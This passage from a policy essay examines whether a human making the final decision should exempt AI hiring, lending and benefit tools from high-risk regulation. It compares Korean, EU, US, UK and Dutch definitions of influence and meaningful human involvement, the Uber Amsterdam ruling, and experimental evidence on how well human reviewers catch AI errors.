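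Now suppose the office is short of staff and refuses anyone with fewer than 8 points for the essay without reading the rest of the file. An applicant gets 5 for the essay and is refused. The mark was sufficient by itself, and it was the largest reason because the office considered nothing else. But this applicant's grades were worth 20 points and the references 15, so even a perfect essay would have brought the total to only 55, and the office would still have refused the applicant. The AI's mark is therefore a principal basis on the first two readings but not on the third.

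An official signed both letters, and the software was the same. An agency that interprets the rule only after looking at its own process could probably clear either version.

OMB wrote "a principal basis" in the memo, not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one, which suggests that the AI output need not be the largest basis. Just Security concluded from the same phrase in the 2024 memo that the output need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. That seems right as a reading of the words, though "important" is no easier to measure than "principal". New York City's rules on hiring software are more definite and cover, among other cases, a score that counts for more than any other criterion. For federal hiring, the federal personnel office instead asks what in fact supplies the justification for the decision (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in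 the Federal Hiring Process*).

The third reading is attractive because it addresses the question an applicant would have: would I have got the scholarship otherwise? But it may be too broad as a threshold for regulation, because in a close contest a factor worth one point in a hundred can change the result, and few people would call that factor principal.

All three readings are also hard to apply, to some degree, because they concern single decisions, while an agency classifies a use of AI that covers thousands. In the scholarship scheme, the essay mark changes the outcome almost only for applicants near 75 points. The AI therefore decides a large share of the awards if most applicants fall between 70 and 80, but few if they are spread widely. The same software with the same weight could matter far more in one year than in the next. To apply the definition seriously, an agency would need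 some idea of how often the output changes the result, and M-25-21 doesn't set a frequency.

### The EU's exemption for systems without material influence

Under the EU's AI Act, a system intended for one of the listed uses is high-risk by default, whoever makes the final decision. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

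A provider can't simply assert that the influence is immaterial. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions, for which the Act's preamble gives examples:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the language of a drafted document.
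- It detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. Software could check afterwards, for instance, whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating the files.

These conditions describe kinds of task, so a provider can compare its product with them before any customer has used it. This avoids much of the difficulty with "principal basis", which depends on how an office works in practice. The conditions on improving completed work and on detecting patterns also require a person to do the work before the AI is used. Most software that employers and lenders buy produces an assessment first, and a person then responds to it.

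The exemption for preparatory tasks is the loosest, because even a narrow preparatory task can determine what the decision-maker knows. A translation comes before the assessment, but an asylum officer who can't read the original depends on it completely, and one mistranslated sentence could lead the officer to deny the claim. HHS's extraction tools raise the same concern.

A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The Act uses the definition in EU data protection law, which describes profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or behaviour. Ranking job applicants by their CVs and scoring borrowers ordinarily fit this definition. The hiring and loan tools that the Korean briefing excluded would therefore usually remain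 high-risk in the EU, however carefully a person reviewed each case.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market and show it to the authorities if they ask. HumanXAI (2026), a guide to the draft guidelines, notes that the provider must also register the system in an EU database, so a regulator can find the exempted systems and read the reasoning. By contrast, a Korean firm can rely on its own review to conclude that it is outside the category, and has no duty to tell anyone.

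No one is likely to test these provisions in practice for some time. The Act required guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish its draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will want to document its reasons well.

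The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 in amendments known as the AI Omnibus. Until then, providers can work out whether they qualify for the exemption, but they face little consequence under the Act if they claim it wrongly.

### Colorado's "substantial factor" and its replacement

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law. It defined a high-risk system as one that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome".

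The third reading of "principal" depends on whether the result would have differed. The word "capable" changes this to whether the output could alter a result, so nobody has to reconstruct a particular applicant's case. In the scholarship example, the AI's essay mark would be a substantial factor in both versions of the scheme, because a low mark could keep some applicant from getting the award. But almost any output that an official takes into account could change the result in a close case. The definition didn't say how likely that had to be, so "substantial" meant less than it does in ordinary speech.

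No court will settle the point, because the law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

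Colorado's new AI law drops the high-risk label and instead regulates "automated decision-making technology" that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists employment, lending, health care and education among the fields the law covers. The technology must process personal data, but it can produce predictions or recommendations rather than decisions.

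According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), material influence means that the tool plays a "meaningful role" in the decision. Under that reading, the test depends on the output's actual effect rather than its potential effect, which was the test in the 2024 law. The law would then not cover a score that officials receive and ignore. This reading would also bring back the uncertainty in the federal memo, because a company would need to know how its staff use the score before it could tell whether the law applied.

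Colorado and the EU now use nearly the same wording, but in the EU a provider of a listed system must show the absence of material influence to be exempt, while in Colorado material influence brings a tool under the law. Colorado's duties are also lighter. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift away from impact assessments and towards notices, explanations after an unfavourable result, a right to correct data and "meaningful human review". A lender can't stay outside the Colorado law just by having officers sign every refusal. It has to ask how much the score influenced their decisions, and if the influence was material, it may owe the applicant another human review.

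## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Colorado's new law provides for "meaningful human review", and a regulator enforcing it needs a way to tell whether a person actually reviewed a decision or only signed it. Data protection law has dealt with this problem the longest. In 1978, France barred its courts from basing assessments of people's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*), and in 1995 the EU extended the rule beyond the courts. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

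### "Solely automated" as a boundary

Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The preamble's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

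An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Human involvement therefore takes a decision outside Article 22 if it comes beforehand, and is a remedy if it comes afterwards. Many other legislators have copied the remedy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 of which include a right to human intervention.

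South Korea has a similar boundary in Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024. It covers decisions by fully automated systems, including AI. Someone whose rights or obligations such a decision seriously affects can refuse it or ask for an explanation. Korea's privacy regulator proposed a standard for this in May 2024. According to the law firm Hwawoo's summary, an organisation that receives a refusal would have to stop applying the decision, unless it has a person process the case again and tells the applicant the result. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is ₩30 million, the same as under the AI Basic Act.

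Both articles use human involvement as a classification criterion, as the ministry did in its January briefing. But data protection law puts the duty on the organisation that makes the decision, and that organisation can find out how its own staff work. The quality of review is therefore a more practical criterion in data protection law than in AI laws that leave classification to the vendor.

### Why regulators had to define involvement

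Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a limit that makes it easy to avoid. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who denies a loan because an algorithm recommended it. One could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, since the decision was largely but not solely automated. On that reading, a bank could avoid the article by having an employee click a button to approve each recommendation.

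European regulators rejected that reading in 2017. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's privacy authorities, wrote in its guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and that a token review doesn't count. Metikoš's Dutch case commentary, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), restates the main condition, that the reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the reviewer should work from all the relevant data.

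Korea's privacy regulator took the same approach. Under its draft standard, a decision counts as fully automated unless a person with proper authority intervened in a "substantive and meaningful" way. South Korea therefore has two different tests for the same loan. If a lender's staff approve every recommendation without reading the files, the system falls outside the AI Basic Act's high-impact category, according to the briefing, but the decisions are still fully automated under the draft standard. An applicant could then refuse the decision under privacy law, even though AI law gave them no protection.

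Nominal human review seems to be common. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and reported in March 2026 that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO doesn't appear to have chosen a representative sample, so the finding can't show what share of employers do this overall. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites inconsistent practice on meaningful involvement as a reason for updating the regulator's guidance.

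### The UK's statutory wording and draft guidance

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The provision took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the official text of the parallel rules for law enforcement, has the same wording.

The Act also now lets organisations automate significant decisions by default, unless they use specially protected data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most consumer credit predictions fall under this looser regime and cites critics who expect the Act to encourage token human involvement. A token reviewer would still spare a firm these four safeguards,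 but the incentive to use one ought to be weaker than under the GDPR, because a firm that admits to full automation no longer faces a ban with exceptions.

The ICO has proposed a fuller definition in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
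- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, though it doesn't treat the list as exhaustive. It also wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

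Under this draft, few of the roles a housing office could give a person would count as meaningful involvement. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before anyone applies. Spot checks are insufficient because nobody looks at the other files. An appeal comes too late to make the original decision a human one. A clerk who only types in applicants' incomes isn't meaningfully involved either. That leaves the officer who reviews a case before the decision letter goes out. If the officer sees only flagged cases, decisions on the others remain solely automated.

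Simple rules are an exception. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. The software only applies that choice, so the ICO treats the decision as the human's. A housing office might make the same argument if it sets a fixed limit on income, but not if its software evaluates each applicant.

In another of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a personnel manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It is an easy case because the manager can understand the records and ask the employee about them. A risk score built from hundreds of details about someone's spending is much harder for a reviewer to check. The ICO tells organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, partly because reviewers may struggle to explain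 or challenge the result.

This guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to finish the guidance over the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027 at the earliest. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement by regulation, so the criteria may change again.

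### California's three conditions

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will place extra duties on businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions about consumers. The term covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which happens when a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". According to the definition of human involvement reproduced by Syrenis, a software vendor, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

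If any of the three conditions is missing, the law treats the decision as having no human involvement, as the law firm Kegler Brown explains. A reviewer who can approve a decision but has no authority to refuse it therefore doesn't count as involved, so California's law doesn't need the word "meaningful".

California's definition comes closest to what the Korean briefing tried to do, because human involvement takes the technology out of the regulated category. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this the "human involvement" exception. They expect fairly senior people to do the reviewing, since junior employees seldom have explicit authority to change decisions. The exception also depends on how each business uses the output, so the same credit model could be regulated at one lender and unregulated at another. Some commenters still found the definition too broad, but California's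 privacy agency (CPPA) disagreed in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published reply to comments.

The UK and Californian definitions differ on what the reviewer must consider. Suppose a credit model recommends refusing an applicant who missed three payments, and the file contains a letter, which the model never processed, explaining that the applicant was in hospital. In California the officer must consider the letter because it is relevant to the decision. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should consider the data and factors "on which the decision was based", and an officer who read that narrowly could confirm the missed payments without opening the letter.

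### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), agrees with California on this point. In its July 2025 guidance, it asks human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The AP names loan applications and online job applications as typical uses in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

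The AP also looks beyond the individual reviewer. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* describes a consultation draft with chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. This scope suits the problem, because even a well-trained officer may be unable to review properly if the software hides the reasons or the manager sets an impossible quota. The AP drew on earlier guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and its employees' experience. The draft itself, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes a complaint that precedents are scarce.

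Some organisations that responded to the draft argued that nobody can intervene meaningfully when an algorithm relies on data and processes that people can't understand, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. Several pointed to techniques for explaining a model's outputs. If those techniques fail for a particular model, training the reviewer won't help. The organisation using the model would have to switch to a simpler one, give the reviewer enough independent information to decide without the output, or accept that its decisions are solely automated.

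### What Uber could not show in Amsterdam

One of the few precedents is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 4 April 2023 in three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. A lower court had found in 2021 that there was enough human involvement in Uber's decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The appeal court overturned that finding (Turner, 2023).

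According to BDK Advokati, Uber's software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then carried out a review. Internal protocols required these employees to examine other facts and circumstances before confirming fraud, much as California's rules will require. For three of the drivers, however, the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

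The court noted that Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions, that the team worked remotely in Krakow, and that the drivers had no chance to be heard. According to the trade site TaxiPoint, Uber also didn't make the reviewers' qualifications clear. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

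The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough.

The court ruled against Uber because the company hadn't proved meaningful human involvement. The court didn't establish that the Krakow team had never read a file, and Uber might have won with better records. The interview was also fairly modest evidence, since a company could interview every driver and still follow the software every time. But an interview gives the reviewer information the software lacked, and it leaves a record that a protocol alone doesn't.

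The Amsterdam court also held that the GDPR's right to information about an automated decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions, so a company that proves meaningful human involvement does not have to provide it. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes, and the person affected would want an explanation just as much. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in such a case in 2020.

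In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. CNIL, the French privacy regulator, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. No court has given a final judgment.

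### Five elements and the records that could prove them

The definitions and the Amsterdam ruling suggest that meaningful involvement has five elements: knowledge, information, time, authority and independence from pressure. Regulators state some of these more explicitly than others.

The ICO and California both ask for a reviewer who understands the output, and the Amsterdam court wanted to know the reviewers' qualifications. Training records mostly show attendance, so better evidence of understanding is a set of short notes in which the reviewer explains, for particular applicants, what the score reflects and where it might be wrong.

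The procedure determines whether the reviewer has enough information. An organisation can keep copies of the screen its reviewers saw and logs of which documents they opened. The logs are fairly conclusive evidence against a claim of review if nobody opened the file, but they can't prove that someone who opened it also read it.

The time spent on each review is also a matter of procedure, and it is easy to overlook because neither the ICO's criteria nor California's conditions set a minimum. The ICO specifies when the review must take place but not how long it should last. An officer with 160 applications in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each, without breaks, and can't analyse much in that time. Caseloads and timestamps would show when reviews are this short. Very short reviews are strong evidence of nominal review, but long ones prove little, since the officer may have left the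 file open without working on it.

A reviewer has authority only if the organisation grants it and the software allows it. The ICO rightly separates the power to alter a decision from the practical ability to influence it, because a manager may have the right to reverse a refusal but no button in the system for doing so. A job description proves the formal power, but past cases in which a reviewer overruled the system and the new result took effect are better proof of authority.

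Independence from pressure appears least often in these definitions. Neither the ICO's five criteria nor California's three conditions mention it, although an employee whose manager punishes disagreement has little real discretion. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system. The piece is opinion, but managers in Poland's employment offices did discourage or forbid overrides. Pressure comes from the organisation, so the evidence is in its procedures: performance targets, bonus rules, and whether employees must justify disagreement in writing but can agree with one click. What later happened to employees who overruled the system would be even stronger evidence.

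None of the five elements concerns the result of the review. The ICO comes closest when it asks for "actual impact on the outcome". It presumably means that the review must be able to change the outcome, as its other criteria suggest, since a careful reviewer who agrees with a correct recommendation changes nothing. An organisation could therefore satisfy all five elements even if its reviewers miss most of the system's errors, and only a test with known errors would reveal this.

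Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer meet the EU AI Act's oversight duties and warn staff about automation bias. Those duties concern how firms design the system and assign people to it. Staff who know about automation bias may still follow the system's output.

### One loan officer under three tests

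Suppose a bank's own credit model recommends approving or refusing each application, and a loan officer follows 490 of its 500 recommendations in a month. The officer might have reached that total in very different ways:

- The officer reads each file and records a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation.
- The officer sees the recommendation first and checks it against the whole file, but still gives it more weight than anything else.
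- The officer accepts recommendations within seconds and departs from one only when a colleague happens to raise a problem.

The table is for an officer who has the necessary training and authority. Its influence test is based on how much weight the output actually has, so a law that applies whenever the output *could* change the result might cover all three versions. In the EU, the answer under Article 22 may also differ if another company supplied the score, because of the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

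| Test | Provisional decision first | Recommendation checked, but given most weight | Recommendation accepted within seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean criterion, as in the January 2026 briefing: does a person make the final judgement? | Not high-impact | Not high-impact | Not high-impact |
| Influence test: how much does the output weigh in the decision? | Probably unregulated, if the officer rarely changes the provisional decision | Regulated | Regulated |
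| Meaningful-involvement test: does the person really review the case? | Human decision | Probably a human decision | Solely automated decision |
| Record that would help most | Timestamped provisional decisions | The officer's written reasons and the log of documents opened | Review times and the log of unopened files |

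## Should a human final decision lower the classification?

On the wording of South Korea's January briefing, a loan officer who studies every file and one who accepts recommendations within seconds both keep the bank's software out of the high-impact category. The result looks odd, but there is a reasonable argument for it, with four premises:

1. In fields such as hiring and lending, AI harms people through wrong outputs that take effect.
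2. A person with the final say will stop enough of those outputs.
3. Applicants and courts can hold that person responsible for the rest.
4. Duties under AI law are costly, so they should fall on systems whose outputs nobody checks.

The conclusion is that a system should not count as high-impact if a human makes the final decision. The underlying idea, that human involvement is a safeguard, is popular well beyond Korea. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

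The first premise is roughly right. Mistakes are the main worry, though an applicant can also suffer from a correct refusal that nobody explains. The cost claim in the fourth premise also has support. Nearly all the startups in the Korean survey that Mok cites had no system for complying with the Act. Jeong Jun-hwa, the parliamentary researcher, told the November seminar that legislators should assess the social and economic effects of new AI rules before adopting them, as Kim Dong-won reports.

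But the fourth premise depends on the second, because it assumes that whoever makes the final decision is checking the output. The second premise needs a standard for "enough". A fair standard is that the person stops so many errors that the legal duties would no longer be worth their cost.

### How many errors the person stops

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI each performed alone and how well they performed together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement the Korean briefing exempts.

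Each result in the analysis is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23, a small effect with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. On tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does, that gap was 0.27.

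When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Adding people to the AI therefore cut the errors from 27 to 10 per 100 pictures, so the second premise seems to hold there. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so adding people raised the errors from 27 to 31 per 100 reviews. The participants may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes on the reviews, but for every 100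 they overturned four more right answers than wrong ones.

This is a problem for the exemption, because firms often buy software for tasks on which they expect it to outperform their staff, and a human final decision was the least effective check in those cases.

Using AI could justify new duties for a bank even if it improves loan decisions on average. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake for everyone who shares some trait, across every branch that uses it, while the mistakes of a hundred loan officers are more likely to differ. A defender of the exemption could object that a bank has no duties under AI law when its officers decide without AI, so it shouldn't take on duties for adding a tool that would probably improve their decisions. That objection relies on average accuracy, and an average over experiments can't show whether reviewers catch a model's particular faults.

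*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 results cover 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that giving a person the final decision may be a poor way to involve them. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause, and the results varied so much between experiments that neither average can be used to predict what will happen at a particular bank.

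### Professionals with a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the second premise more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose whom to hire, or whom to lend to, from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

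One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that they might discriminate if they relied on its model. If human review works as the second premise requires, this group should have been the most sceptical.

Even with the warning and the final say, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, so the model's bias carried into their decisions. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women.

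The professionals often departed from the model's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and they followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. A reviewer can therefore disagree with a system often and still let its bias through, because the disagreements may not be in the cases where the system is biased.

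The experiment was simpler than real hiring because the professionals saw six facts about each applicant and had no file to read or person to question. The generic model also predicted performance more accurately than the other model, so professionals paid by performance had a reason to follow it. But real employers create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override the system and whether their past decisions had turned out well. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), a summary by the Commission's own researchers, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

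### Effort, thresholds and a case that went better

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Any office that asks staff for written reasons only when they disagree with the AI makes correction take extra effort.

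A recommendation can also change how much evidence a reviewer demands before saying yes. In the *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) experiment, participants who saw no recommendation kept a fairly strict threshold, while designs built around recommendations made participants readier to say yes. Experts were better than novices at telling good cases from bad, but their threshold moved just as much. Ordinary performance measures don't show this shift, so a bank with experienced loan officers could find their accuracy satisfactory and miss that the software had changed the standard they applied.

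Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight that policies expect. But Green also discusses Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse were less likely to follow the risk score when it was wrong. Screeners hear the allegation itself, so they can compare the score with it.

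Green's general statement is therefore somewhat too strong, at least as a guide to every kind of review. The bird pictures and the Allegheny screeners suggest that a final decision-maker who is good at the task and has independent information can stop many errors. The second premise is true of such people. But the Korean exclusion covers everyone with the final say, including people in the same position as those who judged the hotel reviews.

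### Who is responsible for the errors that remain

If reviewers miss many errors, the third premise becomes more important. An applicant who was wrongly refused could at least find the person who signed the decision and demand an explanation. A named official with real discretion is worth having because, unlike a machine, an official can be cross-examined or dismissed.

Green doubts that responsibility works this way in practice. Green reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk-scoring tool. Green finds that the documents rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects anyone. The few that do discuss evidence mostly express reservations, especially about officials relying too much on the algorithm. In Green's view, policies that rely on human oversight give a false sense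 of security and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto junior staff.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technological system by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

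Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Shutting off the pumps made the accident worse, but the display had misled the operators, and the managers had put off fixing a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission recognised the systemic problems, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

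The comparison with office decisions is imperfect. A reactor accident makes headlines and leads to an inquiry, but a wrongly refused loan usually does neither, so the more likely outcome for the loan may be that nobody is blamed. Still, loan officers and reactor operators both depend on what the interface shows them and work under conditions that someone else has set. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a system can redirect operators' attention and change how confident they feel, even though they remain formally responsible.

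Holding someone responsible is fair and useful only if they had a real chance to decide otherwise. The vendor chose the training data and the bank set the caseload, and blaming the officer gives neither a reason to change. A stronger third premise would be that the officer, the bank and the vendor all stay answerable for the parts they control.

The exclusion also makes the officer harder to find, because it lifts the requirement to publish the supervisor's name and contact details. The applicant can then hold someone responsible in principle, but has no right under the Act to learn who it is.

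### The duty that can cancel itself

A further problem is that human supervision is itself one of the Article 34 duties for high-impact AI. Suppose a lender's software refuses loans by itself, which makes it high-impact. To provide the required supervision, the lender has an officer make the final decision on each application. Under the briefing, the system is then no longer high-impact, so the lender no longer has to provide that supervision or meet the other duties for high-impact AI.

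If the lender removed the officer, the system would become high-impact again, so the lender has to keep someone in that role. But the Act no longer requires that person to have clear criteria for intervening or the authority to intervene, both of which the ministry's guideline requires for the supervision of high-impact AI.

Whether supervising a high-impact system ends its classification depends on which version of the briefing one uses. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that high-impact AI means "fully automated systems" in critical sectors. If any human intervention stops a system from being fully automated, supervision alone could end the classification, and no operator could both comply with a duty to supervise and stay in the category. If only a human final judgement counts, a system would stay high-impact while someone watched it and occasionally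 stepped in, and would leave the category only if that person made every decision.

Exempting AI systems when a human makes the final decision would be sensible if that decision reliably removed the danger, but it doesn't. Many laws let firms leave a regulated class by changing what they do. A factory that reduces its stock of explosives below a legal limit escapes the rules for larger stocks, and few people would object, because a smaller stock is less dangerous. But a lender that adds a human final decision meets one duty and escapes the others without solving the problem those duties were meant to address.

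The other duties also make human review work better. An officer is more likely to notice a wrong score if the vendor has assessed where the model fails and explained its main criteria. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for feedback on past decisions, and an organisation can't provide that without records. The exclusion removes these duties, so it weakens the human review used to justify it.

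### The price of a nominal approver

A yes-or-no rule about who makes the final decision also affects how many reviewers firms hire. Suppose a lender handles 50,000 applications a year. Fifteen minutes of real review for each would take 12,500 hours, or roughly seven full-time employees. Ten seconds for each would take about 139 hours, less than a month's work for one employee. Both would earn the same exemption under the briefing, so a firm that wants only the exemption will choose the ten-second review.

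Green calls the general problem a regulatory loophole. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* makes the same complaint about the GDPR, arguing that companies can avoid its protections merely by setting up human review departments. This oversimplifies current European law, since regulators there don't count a token review and the Amsterdam court made Uber prove that its reviewers did more than sign. But it describes well what happens under a rule that counts token reviews.

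The exclusion also gives some firms that would otherwise have automated everything a reason to keep an employee in the process, and a few of those employees will read the files. The argument about nominal approvers is a prediction based on costs, and it doesn't show that Korean firms have hired any. Fines are low and suspended for now, so firms have little reason yet to spend money on avoiding the high-impact category. That reason would grow if the National Assembly raised the penalties, so the exclusion would be least reliable when the duties began to matter.

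### Replies for the exclusion

A law that regulated AI by field alone would catch trivial tools, as defenders of the Korean position can argue. Hiring software includes tools that correct typing errors and tools that book interview rooms, and neither should need a risk-management plan.

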